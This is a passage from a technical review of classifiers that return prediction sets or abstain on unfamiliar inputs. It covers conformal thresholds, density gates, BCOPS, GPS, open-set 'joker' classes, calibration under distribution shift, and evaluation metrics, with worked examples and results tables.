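Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested images altered to fool a network. Some attacks make the smallest change that produces any error. At α = 0.5, the prediction sets still contained the true class for about half of these images, as intended, but also contained the class suggested by the attack for more than a third. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class had to change the images more. Most of these images got the empty set, ∅, and the sets contained the true class for none of the images under one attack and 10.5% under another.

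The last experiment tested a face classifier on images from a new source. The network, which classified faces as male or female, was 96.3% accurate on held-out images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On IMDB-Wiki, a collection with more varied poses, its accuracy was 57.7%, barely better than guessing. With class thresholds on the same network's features, coverage on CelebA was close to 1 − α, and nearly all the misses were empty sets. On IMDB-Wiki, coverage no longer matched 1 − α, but the user could still choose the kind of failure by changing α. A low α gave high coverage but many sets containing both sexes, and a high α gave few wrong answers but many empty sets.

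That flexibility is useful, although with only two classes it's easy to get high coverage by returning both. The guarantee no longer held, because it assumes that new members of a class come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if inputs and labels can change in any way, no method can find the right threshold for every class without labelled examples from the new source.

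### The price of treating classes separately

Estimating each class's density separately lets the builder add or remove a class without retraining anything else. But the classifier then doesn't use what distinguishes one class from another.

Guan and Tibshirani's example, from a paper discussed below, shows how serious this problem can be. Two classes have means of 0 and 3 in the first of ten features and are identical in the other nine, which are standard normal noise. With normal densities, the threshold is a limit on the squared distance from the class mean. With only the first feature and α = 0.05, the limit is 3.8. A typical member of the second class has a squared distance of 9 from the mean of the first, so the classifier rules out the first class. With all ten features, the limit rises to 18.3, while the typical member's squared distance rises only to about 18, with 9 from the first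 feature and 9 from the noise. The classifier therefore includes the first class for about half the members of the second, even though the first feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly.

The number of wrong classes in a set also tends to grow with the total number of classes. In the ImageNet test, sets contained 2.7 classes on average. About half of the sets included the true class, so an average of 2.2 classes per set were wrong. Each of the 999 wrong classes had, on average, about a 0.2% chance of being included. With ten times as many classes of the same kind, an average set would contain about 22 wrong ones. Prediction also slows down, because the classifier must evaluate a density for every class. Hechtlinger and colleagues list this slowdown as a drawback.

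They offer a partial remedy, which is to subtract the densities of the other classes:

p(x|y) − λ Σ p(x|k), summed over every class k other than y

On a small dataset of iris flowers, this gave boundaries between the species much like those of ordinary classifiers, and inputs far from all the data still got ∅. Setting the thresholds on held-out examples still guarantees the coverage, since the argument works for any score. But adding a class now changes the scores of all the other classes.

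Separate thresholds are also sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose 6% of the held-out examples labelled C really belong to A. These mislabelled examples have the lowest densities under C, so the 5% threshold falls among them. The classifier then accepts C for every input within about 7 of C's mean, including x = 1, 5 and 10. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) studies label errors in BCOPS, a later method of this kind.

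### Using unlabelled inputs to shape the sets

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, developed BCOPS to bring back the comparison between classes. They start from a general problem: find the sets with the smallest average size, given that each class must have coverage of at least 1 − α. The solution depends on the weight μ(x) that each input gets in the average. For every choice of μ, the classifier should include class y when

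p(x|y) / μ(x)

is above a threshold set at the α quantile for that class. Giving every point in the input space the same weight leads to class densities. Using the density of the training data, p(x), leads to the class probability divided by the class's share, as in an ordinary conformal classifier. BCOPS uses the density of the inputs that the classifier meets in use, which includes any unknown ones. A class then gets in only if it explains a large enough part of the inputs that actually occur near x.

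BCOPS estimates this ratio without estimating either density. For each class, it trains an ordinary classifier to tell that class's training examples from unlabelled inputs collected where the system will be used. To keep the guarantee, it splits both groups in half, trains on one half of each and ranks the examples in the other.

In a simulation, Guan and Tibshirani added unknown inputs that were shifted by 3 in the second feature to the two classes with ten features. All three methods aimed at 95% coverage and achieved between 94% and 97%:

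| Score | Unknown inputs given ∅ | Known inputs given only the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Class density | 46% | 57% |
| Class probability | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The noise features make the class density bad at both separating the known classes and detecting the unknown inputs. The class probability separates the known classes, but estimating it doesn't require the second feature, which is the only one that reveals the unknown inputs. BCOPS learns from the unlabelled inputs that the second feature matters.

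They also trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten. BCOPS handled the unseen digits best. Class probabilities came second, ahead of class densities, so the features that distinguish the known digits must also have helped to detect the unseen ones. On the known digits, class probabilities did slightly better than BCOPS, and class densities did far worse than both.

BCOPS doesn't always reject more unknown inputs than thresholds on class densities do. In the running example, suppose again that 28.6% of inputs are unknown and spread evenly from −10 to 30. With exact densities and α = 0.05, BCOPS would accept A from about −2.8 to 1.7, instead of from −1.96 to 1.96. It excludes A from part of the overlap with B, where including A is often wasteful, and offsets the added misses by accepting A farther out on the other side, where few inputs occur. The pair {A, B} becomes less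 common, but the classifier accepts about 29% of the unknown inputs instead of 25%. This can happen because BCOPS minimizes the average size of the sets, and rejecting unknown inputs is only one way to reduce it.

The unlabelled inputs can also be used to estimate what share of unknown inputs get ∅. Suppose that of 1,000 unlabelled inputs, 190 get ∅, and the builder estimates that 800 belong to known classes. If 5% of known inputs get ∅, they account for 40 of the empty sets. The other 150 come from the 200 unknown inputs, so 75% of unknown inputs get ∅. Guan and Tibshirani estimate the share of each known class from regions where its members are common and unknown inputs are assumed not to occur. If unknown inputs occur there, the estimates will be wrong.

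Wang and Qiao (2023), in *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes*, also use unlabelled inputs but do not estimate a density ratio. For each class, their method, GPS, searches for a region that contains at least a given share of the class's training examples and as few unlabelled inputs as possible. A penalty favours small regions. Each class is a separate problem, so the classes can run in parallel on many computers. A second version also learns a weight for each feature and can set the weights of useless features to zero.

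An earlier preprint of the work, *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (2022), compares GPS with class densities and BCOPS. Each cell in the table gives the share of unknown inputs that got ∅, followed by the average set size for known inputs:

| Test | Class densities | BCOPS | GPS | GPS with feature weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated classes, 8 noise features | 97.7%, 1.62 | 76.7%, 1.34 | 99.8%, 1.29 | 99.2%, 1.28 |
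| Three simulated rings, 98 noise features | 33.3%, 2.65 | 26.4%, 2.48 | 97.6%, 2.18 | 100%, 1.32 |
| Handwritten digits | 3.2%, 2.69 | 46.9%, 1.47 | 64.7%, 1.26 | 71.7%, 1.15 |
| Speech sounds | 25.1%, 2.33 | 68.4%, 1.84 | 98.2%, 1.46 | 95.8%, 1.41 |

The target coverage was 95% in the first test and 99% in the others. In the digit test, 0, 6, 8 and 9 were known and the other six digits were unknown. GPS did far better there than class densities, which almost never gave ∅ and returned more than half of the known classes for an average known digit.

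Some of this advantage should be discounted because BCOPS and GPS were trained on unlabelled samples of the classes they had to reject, while class densities were not. As with the mixture method of Narasimhan and colleagues, the benefit may shrink when the next unknown class is a different one. Feature weighting also missed its 99% coverage target for all four known digits, with coverage between 97.0% and 98.6%. Missing more known inputs makes it easier to reject unknown ones. A likely cause of the shortfall is that the experimenters chose the tuning parameters on the same held-out examples they used to set the thresholds, which the guarantee doesn't allow. The method is meant for many classes, but none of these four tests has more than four known classes.

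In *Deep Generalized Prediction Set Classifier and Its Theoretical Guarantees*, Wang and Qiao replace the original functions with a neural network so the method can handle large datasets. They report that it outperforms the comparison methods on several benchmarks.

Both BCOPS and GPS allow class proportions to change and new classes to appear, but they assume that inputs from each known class follow the same distribution as in training. A new camera could break this assumption. Both methods also depend on the unlabelled sample, so adapting them to new kinds of input requires collecting another sample and retraining.

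### A place in the set for new classes

An empty set always counts as a miss, so none of these methods can reach their target coverage over all inputs if new classes are common. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the coverage of an ordinary conformal classifier can't exceed 1 minus the probability of a new class. In one of their examples, half of all new inputs belong to an unseen class, so coverage is at most 50% even if the target is 90%.

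They solve this by adding a "joker" to the possible classes to stand for every class not yet seen. A set that contains the joker counts as correct if the true class is new. The classifier can then return {A, joker}, meaning that the input belongs either to A or to a new class. Neither {A} nor ∅ can express this.

To decide when to include the joker, Xie and colleagues use an idea from ecology. Good and Turing estimated the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species by the share of animals so far that are the only one of their species. In the same way, if M₁ of n training examples are the only members of their class, the evidence for a possible new class is

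(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

This number is a p-value, and the classifier leaves out the joker if the p-value is below a chosen limit. If 29 of 999 examples are each the only member of their class, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. That is above a limit of 0.02, so with that limit the classifier would add the joker to every set.

A refined version also scores how closely the input resembles members of the classes with at least two examples, and counts only those of the 29 examples that score at least as high. If ten of them do, the p-value is 11/1,000 and the classifier leaves out the joker. A similar test for seen classes lets the classifier return the joker alone when the input fits none of them. The limits for the two tests and the α for the ordinary set must add up to the total share of misses that the user allows. Xie and colleagues also describe a way to choose this split from the data. They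 note that it may invalidate the guarantee in theory, although coverage held up in their experiments.

The method assumes that new classes keep appearing as they did while the builder was collecting the training data. This is reasonable for recognising species or faces, where many classes have only one example, but not for a disease that doesn't yet exist. With 1,000 examples each of A, B and C, no class has exactly one member, so the p-value is 1/3,001 for every input, and the classifier would leave out the joker even at x = 20. Xie and colleagues also distinguish between new classes from the usual distribution and outliers, and suggest combining their method with one that abstains on outliers.

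## Choosing thresholds: abstention against coverage

Because an empty set counts as a miss, coverage on known inputs is the product of two rates:

coverage = acceptance rate × coverage among accepted inputs

In the ImageNet test by Hechtlinger and colleagues, coverage was 50% and 25.2% of the sets were empty, so the non-empty sets contained the true class 50/74.8 = 67% of the time. The 67% figure is more relevant than the 50% figure if a person can easily deal with the refused images, but not if every image needs an automatic answer.

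The identity also implies that total coverage can't exceed the acceptance rate. If a gate refuses 15% of known inputs, total coverage can't reach 90%, even if every accepted input gets the full list of classes. In the running example, a gate with a threshold of 0.02 accepts 97% of known inputs. Under the 1.6, 0.6 utility, 93% of the accepted inputs get a set that contains the true class, so total coverage is 90%.

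### Dividing the misses between the gate and the set

Suppose a builder wants 90% coverage and lets the gate refuse 2% of known inputs. The builder sorts the density scores of 999 held-out known inputs and takes the 20th smallest as the threshold, because 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The reasoning about ranks is the same as for class thresholds.

If the gate refuses at most 2% of known inputs and the prediction set would miss the true class for at most 8% of them, total coverage is at least 90%. This bound holds whether or not the two failures are independent. Coverage is above 90% if the set would also have missed some of the refused inputs.

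The 2% is again only an average. With 999 examples, the true refusal rate lies between about 1.3% and 2.8% in 90% of cases. A builder who needs a firm limit can set a slightly lower target.

### Giving a utility-maximising set a coverage guarantee

Keeping the set's misses below 8% takes a separate step, because maximising expected utility doesn't aim at any particular coverage. Even with exact class probabilities, coverage depends on the utility. In the running example without a gate, the results are:

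| Utility | Worth of a correct pair | Misses | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 0.6 utility | 0.65 | 6.4% | 1.10 |
| 2.2, 1.2 utility | 0.80 | 3.1% | 1.22 |
| F5 | 0.96 | 0.3% | 1.49 |

With poor probabilities, coverage can be much lower than the user expects. Tuning the penalty on set size on held-out examples corrects this. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a tuning procedure for any family of sets that only grow as a parameter moves in one direction. They mention utility maximisation as an alternative that they don't pursue, but the two methods can be combined.

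Raising β in the Fβ family can only add classes to the best set, as required. This is because the expected utility of the s most probable classes is proportional to P(S|x)/(s + β²), and raising β reduces this value proportionally less for large sets than for small ones. At β = 0 the classifier returns only the top class, and as β grows without bound it returns the full list. The builder counts the misses on the held-out examples for a range of β values and picks the smallest β for which that value and all larger ones meet the limit on misses.

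How many misses the limit allows depends on the guarantee. With 999 examples and a target of 8%:

- 79 misses are acceptable if the 8% only has to hold on average over possible held-out samples. This is conformal risk control, a later method that *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes as a possible bridge to abstention, since the loss it limits could also charge for abstaining.
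- 68 are acceptable if the builder wants 90% confidence that the true miss rate is below 8%. Bates and colleagues recommend this exact binomial calculation when each set is simply right or wrong.
- 46 are acceptable under the simplest bound in their paper, which subtracts √(ln 10 / 2n) from the target. They present it only as an illustration.

The loss can also depend on the class that the set leaves out. In an example with brain scans, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to missing a stroke and 0.1 to missing a normal scan. The procedure then limits the average loss instead of the share of misses.

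### Coverage among accepted inputs

A doctor who sees a non-empty set wants to know how often such sets contain the true class. The 8% limit doesn't give this rate, because it applies to all known inputs, including those the gate refuses. The gate may refuse mostly inputs whose sets would have been correct. In the worst case, every miss remains, and the miss rate among accepted inputs is 0.08/0.98 = 8.2% if the gate refuses 2% of known inputs, or 0.08/0.50 = 16% if it refuses half.

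Density gates tend to remove easy inputs, because the class is often clear on the outer slopes. In the running example, adding the gate raises the miss rate under the 1.6, 0.6 utility from 6.4% to 6.6%. Other kinds of selection can raise the miss rate far more. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug candidates that used prediction sets with a nominal miss rate of 1%. Among the candidates whose set contained only "active", the ones a chemist would pursue, more than 30% of the sets were wrong. These errors barely affect the overall miss rate if few candidates get that set. If 2% do and a third of those sets are wrong, they add only about 0.7 percentage points to it.

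*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the threshold for prediction sets should come only from examples that pass the same selection rule as new inputs. With a density gate, the builder first fixes the gate using one part of the held-out data, then runs another part through it and calibrates the prediction sets on the examples it accepts. These examples follow the same distribution as accepted new inputs, so the usual coverage guarantee applies to those inputs.

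The gate has to be fixed beforehand because a threshold fitted to the same examples depends on them but not on a new input, which breaks the symmetry between them. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* offers two methods for builders who can't spare a separate sample. One recomputes the gate's threshold for every new input, with that input included, which restores the symmetry but is slow. The other computes both thresholds once and adds safety margins.

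In tests on CIFAR-10 with a miss rate limit of 10% and an acceptance rate of 70%, the version with margins missed 9.5% to 9.6% of the accepted images. This is suspiciously close to the limit, because the margins in the paper's proof should have kept the miss rate below 8% with the 10,000 calibration images it describes. The experiments appear to have used smaller margins. The paper also states that its guarantee doesn't cover the result of its search for the smallest sets. All four acceptance scores in the tests came from the network's class scores, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a density gate.

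Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues point out in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) that choosing the smallest of several valid sets can void the coverage guarantee that each had on its own. They propose a more stable way of choosing that preserves coverage.

A guarantee can still hold after a search over thresholds if the calculation accounts for the search. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) splits the data into three parts, for training, listing candidate threshold pairs, and testing those pairs. At a chosen confidence level, the method guarantees an upper limit on the loss among accepted inputs and lower limits on the acceptance rate and on the average utility, which includes a penalty for abstentions. If no listed pair meets these limits, the method reports that the task is infeasible. On one image-segmentation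 collection, it could certify an acceptance rate 22 points higher than a simpler bound could, but on another the simpler bound did better.

### Measuring coverage with an interval

Joint training of predictor and gate doesn't remove the need for this step. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains the two together for numerical outcomes and leaves calibration on accepted inputs as an extension. Feng and colleagues take another route. They estimate the coverage that a finished model has among accepted inputs and put a confidence interval around it. If the gate accepts a of the held-out inputs and a share θ of their sets contain the true class, the 95% interval is approximately

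θ ± 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/a)

For example, if the gate accepts 980 inputs and 902 of the sets are right, θ is 0.920 and the interval runs from 0.903 to 0.937.

A single split wastes data, so Feng and colleagues divide the examples into five parts and train five models, each on four parts, then test each model on the remaining part. The final model answers each input with one of the five, chosen at random. Every example is used for both training and testing, and the interval is about half as wide as for a single model.

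*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, the later version of the paper, applies this to the intensive-care patients and compares the estimates with 6,000 patients held out from the whole procedure:

| Prediction | Intended coverage | Estimate and 95% interval | Coverage on held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 90% | 93.8% (93.4–94.2%) | 93.9% |
| Length of stay | 80% | 75.9% (75.2–76.6%) | 75.6% |

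Both intervals contain the coverage measured on the held-out patients, but neither contains the intended coverage. The length-of-stay intervals fall four points short of the stated 80%, and a hospital relying on that figure would not have known. The method detects such a shortfall but doesn't correct it. It still did better than an older check that the authors also used in the earlier version. That check adjusted the predicted risk of death with a fitted logistic curve and calculated the coverage from the adjusted probabilities. For the five single models, it estimated coverage of 96.2% to 96.9%, while the measured coverage was 94.7% to 95.6%.

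### Costs, a refusal rate or a curve

A builder can derive the thresholds from stated costs. Feng and colleagues suggest setting δ to the cost of consulting an expert, relative to the loss from a prediction. In the running example with δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the joint rule refuses the members of C that lie more than 1.95 from the mean, about 5% of the class. Each refusal lowers the utility from 1 to 0.5, an average loss of 0.026 per member of C. Halving λ would cut the refusals in C to 2.3% but raise the share of unknown inputs accepted from 24% to 28%.

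A builder who can't put a number on λ can start from a tolerable share of refused known inputs instead. The next table shows what a plain density gate does in the example for four such limits, with unknown inputs again spread evenly from −10 to 30:

| Known inputs refused | Density threshold | A and B refused, each | C refused | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.75% | 1.5% | 29% |
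| 2% | 0.013 | 1.5% | 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 0.027 | 3.75% | 7.5% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.047 | 7.5% | 15% | 19% |

Refusing ten times as many inputs catches only about a third of the unknown inputs that the gate would otherwise accept, because most of them lie among the known inputs. Under these assumptions, a limit of 1% or 2% is more sensible than 10%.

The remaining option is to plot the error rate among accepted inputs against the acceptance rate and pick a point on the curve. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* gives such a curve for a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course. Its test data held 4,359 cases, and the model abstained on those where it was least confident:

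| Cases accepted | Error among accepted | Withdrawing students flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6% | 47% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 36% |
| 50% | 10.6% | 24% |

The slope of the curve is more informative than its height. Reducing coverage from 100% to 80% removes 872 cases, of which the model would have got 36% wrong. Going from 80% to 50% removes another 1,308, of which it would have got 20% wrong. If an abstention is 0.3 times as bad as an error, only the first step is worth taking.

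The last column shows why the error rate alone can mislead. At 50% acceptance, the model has a lower error rate on the cases it accepts, but it flags only half as many of the students who go on to withdraw. Unless someone reviews the refused cases, the students among them who will withdraw are missed.

A builder who picks a point from the curve has used that data to choose the threshold, so the reported coverage or error rate should come from fresh examples, as in Yu and Liu's three-way split.

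### What calibration on known inputs can't promise

None of these methods can guarantee how many unknown inputs the gate will catch. The last column of the density-gate table depends entirely on the assumption that unknown inputs are spread evenly. If they clustered around x = 1, the gate would accept nearly all of them at every threshold in the table, and the held-out known inputs would look the same. Kim and Yoon's tests show the same problem on real data, where false acceptance rates varied widely even though the refusal rate for known images was always 5%.

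The guarantees for known inputs also lapse when the data shift. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* calibrated its thresholds on one source of skin images and then applied them to images from other devices. The intended coverage was 90%:

| Measure | Original source | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the sets | 90.4% | 84.2% |
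| Average set size | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Cases that the model kept | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Under the shift, the model returned larger sets and kept far fewer cases. This offset part of the effect, but the error rate on the cases it kept still rose from 2.1% to 7.0%. Monitoring the acceptance rate would have given a useful warning, since it fell by almost two thirds and can be measured without labels.

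A hospital with labelled examples from a new camera could keep its network and recalibrate only the thresholds. Bates and colleagues note that their guarantee holds even if the training data came from somewhere else, as long as the calibration data match the inputs in use.

Without such examples, the builder can prepare for shifts by using data from several sources. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, aimed for a set predictor that catches at least 90% of each class in sources it has never seen. The sources were patients in a collection of tissue scans, combinations of region and year in satellite images, and camera locations in wildlife photographs. Each cell gives the share of new sources that reached the target, followed by the median set size:

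| Method | Tissue scans | Satellite images | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class only | 63%, 1.00 | 8%, 1.00 | 71%, 1.00 |
| Thresholds for the average source | 33%, 1.24 | 23%, 1.10 | 73%, 1.14 |
| Most lenient threshold of any source | 93%, 1.79 | 43%, 1.17 | 86%, 2.00 |
| SET-COVER | 71%, 1.05 | 72%, 1.10 | 82%, 1.01 |

Thresholds that give 90% coverage on average leave many individual sources below that level. Using the most lenient threshold found in any training source helps, but the median set size on the tissue task is then 1.79. Since that task has only two classes, the classifier returns both most of the time. SET-COVER instead trains the network to keep sets small while meeting the coverage target in every training source. It gives a class more weight in any source where the sets omit that class too often. It gives the best balance between coverage and set size, though its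 results varied by up to 22 points between runs.

Even this works only if new sources differ in the way the training sources did. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that if sources can differ arbitrarily and there are two or more features, even a linear predictor that does well on the training sources, however many there are, is not guaranteed to do well on the next one. Enough training sources do give a guarantee if the inputs of each class are normally distributed with a covariance that changes only in scale between sources.

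### Who gets refused

An overall limit doesn't control how refusals are distributed. A gate with a 2% limit could refuse every member of a group that makes up 2% of inputs and still meet the limit. The imbalance is milder in the running example, where the density gate refuses C twice as often as A or B, although the classes are equally common. This happens because C has sparse regions on both sides, while A and B each have the other as a neighbour.

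Abstaining on small groups is partly by design. Feng and colleagues write that their volume penalty encourages the model to do so for minority populations with few observations. This is reasonable if predictions for those patients would be poor, but it also means the patients least represented in the data get the least help from the model.

Coverage of accepted inputs can also differ between classes. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* reports 88.4% coverage for a coronary artery disease classifier with a target of 85%. Coverage was 92.7% for one class and 83.6% for the other. Prediction sets therefore left out the true class more than twice as often for the second class (16.4% against 7.3%), although the paper calls the two coverage rates comparable. With a target of 90%, coverage exceeded the target for both classes (96.7% and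 91.9%), and the average set grew from 1.10 to 1.28 classes.

Setting a separate threshold for each group, as for each class, addresses the problem more directly than aiming higher overall. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of calibration for language models that can decline to answer. As with rare classes, the obstacle is a lack of data, since limiting refusals within a group to 2% requires at least 49 held-out members. A lower threshold for a rare group also lets in more unknown inputs that resemble its members.

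Measuring coverage for each group is easier than guaranteeing it, and Feng and colleagues' interval works for any group the builder defines in advance. But if a group has only 50 accepted members and 92% coverage, the interval extends about 7.5 points in each direction, which is too wide to rule out a serious shortfall in coverage.

More training data from the group can reduce refusals caused by a lack of data. Feng and colleagues' model for predicting death refused most younger patients when trained only on those over 50, but accepted patients of every age at a high rate after training on all ages. The length-of-stay model still refused many of the youngest patients, because stays in neonatal intensive care vary so much that more examples didn't make them predictable.

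## Testing the finished classifier

Calibration on known inputs can't show how a classifier handles new classes or conditions, so the builder has to test it on those too. There is no agreed way to do this. Franc and colleagues point out that the usual metrics evaluate either the class predictions or the detection of unknown inputs, but not both together.

### Four groups of test inputs

A full test uses four groups of inputs and reports each one separately:

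- Known inputs from the same source as the training data. All inputs from one patient should be either in training or in the test, or the test will contain near copies of training examples.
- Members of new classes that resemble the known ones.
- Inputs that are plainly different from the training data.
- Members of known classes under changed conditions, such as a new camera or hospital.

None of these inputs should play any part in building the classifier, including the choice of network, density score and threshold.

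To test the classifier on a realistic new class, the builder can leave a known class out of training, as when checking a density score. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, for example, leaves out immature blood cells called blasts and tests whether the model recognises them as abnormal. The builder should repeat this with several classes, because a thousand images of one left-out class show precisely how the gate treats that class but are only one example of a new class.

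Inputs that clearly differ from the training data make an easier test, but some classifiers fail it. *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* trained classifiers on cells from one tissue and tested them on another, where the right response was to refuse every cell. Two methods refused nearly all the cells in four such tests. A support vector machine with a refusal threshold usually did well too. But when it was trained on mouse pancreas cells and tested on mouse brain cells, it labelled every cell it didn't refuse as a beta cell, the pancreatic cell that makes insulin.

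Tests under changed conditions should include shifts of several sizes. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* shifted its inputs step by step. The uncertainty score of a random forest hardly changed until the shift passed 0.4 on the study's scale, then rose suddenly. A test with only one large shift would not have shown that the score hardly responds to smaller ones.

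The true class of a shifted input is still one of the listed classes, so ∅ counts as refusing a known input. Refusal may still be better if the predicted set would have been wrong. The builder can check this by rerunning the refused inputs with the gate switched off. If the resulting sets have a mean utility below 1 − δ, refusing those inputs was the better outcome.

Test data leaks into an evaluation most easily through the choice of threshold. *Cell-type annotation with accurate unseen cell-type identification using multiple references* reports results with each method's default threshold and with one based on the true share of cells of unseen types, which nobody knows in advance. *CeLLTra* sets its threshold at the median score of the test set, so half the test cells fall on each side regardless of how many are of unseen types.

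### What each measure hides

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of known inputs that get a non-empty set | Whether those sets are any good, and which classes the gate refuses |
| Coverage among accepted inputs | Share of non-empty sets that contain the true class | Set size, and poor coverage of rare classes |
| Average set size | Classes per non-empty set | Whether the sets are right |
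| Mean utility | Average of u(y, S) over accepted known inputs | How many inputs the gate refused |
| Unknown inputs given ∅ | Share of unknown inputs that the gate refuses | How many known inputs it refused as well |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Share of pairs in which the score ranks a known input above an unknown one | Performance at the threshold in use |
| False positives at 95% true positives | Errors on one group when the threshold is right for 95% of the other | Performance at every other threshold |

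Two gates with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of unknown inputs. Suppose one gate scores 80% of unknown inputs below every known input and the remaining 20% above every known input. Its AUROC is 0.80, and it can catch 80% of unknown inputs without refusing any known ones. A second gate also has an AUROC of 0.80, but its scores for known and unknown inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread. When it refuses 5% of known inputs, it catches only 32% of unknown ones.

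AUROC also ignores what the classifier predicts for the inputs it accepts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tests language models that call software functions. One uncertainty score overtook another when the system refused the 30% of requests with the highest uncertainty, but their AUROC values did not show this change.

The last measure in the table has two incompatible versions, so a report should state which one it uses. Most image benchmarks treat known inputs as the positives and report the share of unknown inputs accepted when the gate accepts 95% of known ones. Novello and colleagues treat unknown inputs as the positives and report the share of known inputs refused when the gate refuses 95% of unknown ones. The first gate above scores 20% on the benchmark version and 100% on theirs, because it can't refuse 95% of unknown inputs without also refusing every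 known one.

Novello and colleagues also warn that small test sets can make both AUROC and this measure look too good. They propose corrected versions that, with a chosen probability, do not overstate performance. A rough 95% interval is a useful first check. If 80% of 500 unknown test inputs get ∅, the interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either way, and with 50 inputs it extends about 11.

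### Comparing classifiers at equal acceptance

A gate can always reject more unknown inputs by also rejecting more known ones. In the running example, the same density score accepted 29% of unknown inputs at a lenient threshold and 19% at a strict one. Someone who saw only those two figures might think they came from different scores.

Mean utility has the reverse problem, because a classifier can raise it by refusing inputs whose top classes are tied. The fix is to set every classifier's threshold so that it accepts the same share of held-out known inputs, say 95%, before comparing utility and the share of unknown inputs given ∅. *SCOD* (2024) makes the acceptance rate a constraint in the problem definition. The user sets a minimum acceptance rate for known inputs and a relative penalty for accepting an unknown one, and the best classifier has the lowest combined loss among those that meet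 the minimum.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

A comparison of classifiers at one acceptance rate may not hold at another. An accuracy-rejection curve covers every rate by plotting accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share refused, with the most doubtful inputs refused first. It shows the same trade-off as the error curve used for choosing thresholds. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed these curves for classifiers that may refuse, because earlier comparisons had required every classifier to label every sample.

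If the classifier refuses inputs at random, the inputs it keeps are as hard on average as those it refuses, so accuracy stays the same and the curve is flat. A flat curve means the user loses answers without gaining accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about music, uses random refusal as one bound and an oracle that refuses every wrong answer before any correct one as the other. In the running example, a classifier that returns only the top class is wrong on 10.7% of known inputs, so an oracle would reach 100% accuracy after refusing 10.7% of them.

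The curve depends on which inputs are in the test. The next table gives accuracy in the running example for known inputs alone and for a mixture in which 28.6% of inputs are unknown. The unknown inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 30, and accepting one counts as an error.

| Refused first | Known only: none refused | Known only: 20% refused | Mixture: none refused | Mixture: 30% refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
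| Lowest top class probability | 89% | 96% | 64% | 61% |
| Lowest density | 89% | 87% | 64% | 81% |
| Random inputs | 89% | 89% | 64% | 64% |

Refusing by density is slightly worse than refusing at random on known inputs, because density gates tend to remove easy inputs, but it is far better than refusing by class probability on a mixture of known and unfamiliar inputs. A flat accuracy-rejection curve is therefore a reason to discard a density gate only if it was measured on the mixture. For a classifier that returns sets, the vertical axis should show mean utility instead of accuracy.

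Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which mixes the quality of the refusals with the quality of the predictions. A classifier that is 95% accurate and refuses at random has an area of 0.95, and so does one that is 70% accurate but refuses all its errors first. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* adds a second number, the percentage of steps at which the curve does not fall. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) cautions that the curves are a coarse visual check and don't allow rigorous statistical comparison.

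*CUSP* (2026) notes that the area under the curve is an offline measure and doesn't by itself show that an abstention policy works. The tester computes it by ranking a complete test set, but a deployed classifier has to decide whether to abstain on each input using a threshold fixed beforehand.

### One score that includes the empty set

To choose between classifiers, the builder eventually needs a single number. A simple scheme gives ∅ a score of 1 on an unknown input and 0 on a known one. A non-empty set scores its utility u(y, S), which is 0 if the input is unknown. If a share π of inputs are unknown, the average score is

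(1 − π) × acceptance rate × mean utility + π × share of unknown inputs given ∅

Suppose classifier 1 accepts 95% of known inputs with a mean utility of 0.85 and refuses 60% of unknown ones. Classifier 2 accepts 85% with a mean utility of 0.90 and refuses 95%. On known inputs alone they score 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.808 and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. The result depends on π:

| Share of unknown inputs | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
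|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.808 | 0.765 |
| 5% | 0.797 | 0.774 |
| 10% | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| 20% | 0.766 | 0.802 |
| 50% | 0.704 | 0.858 |

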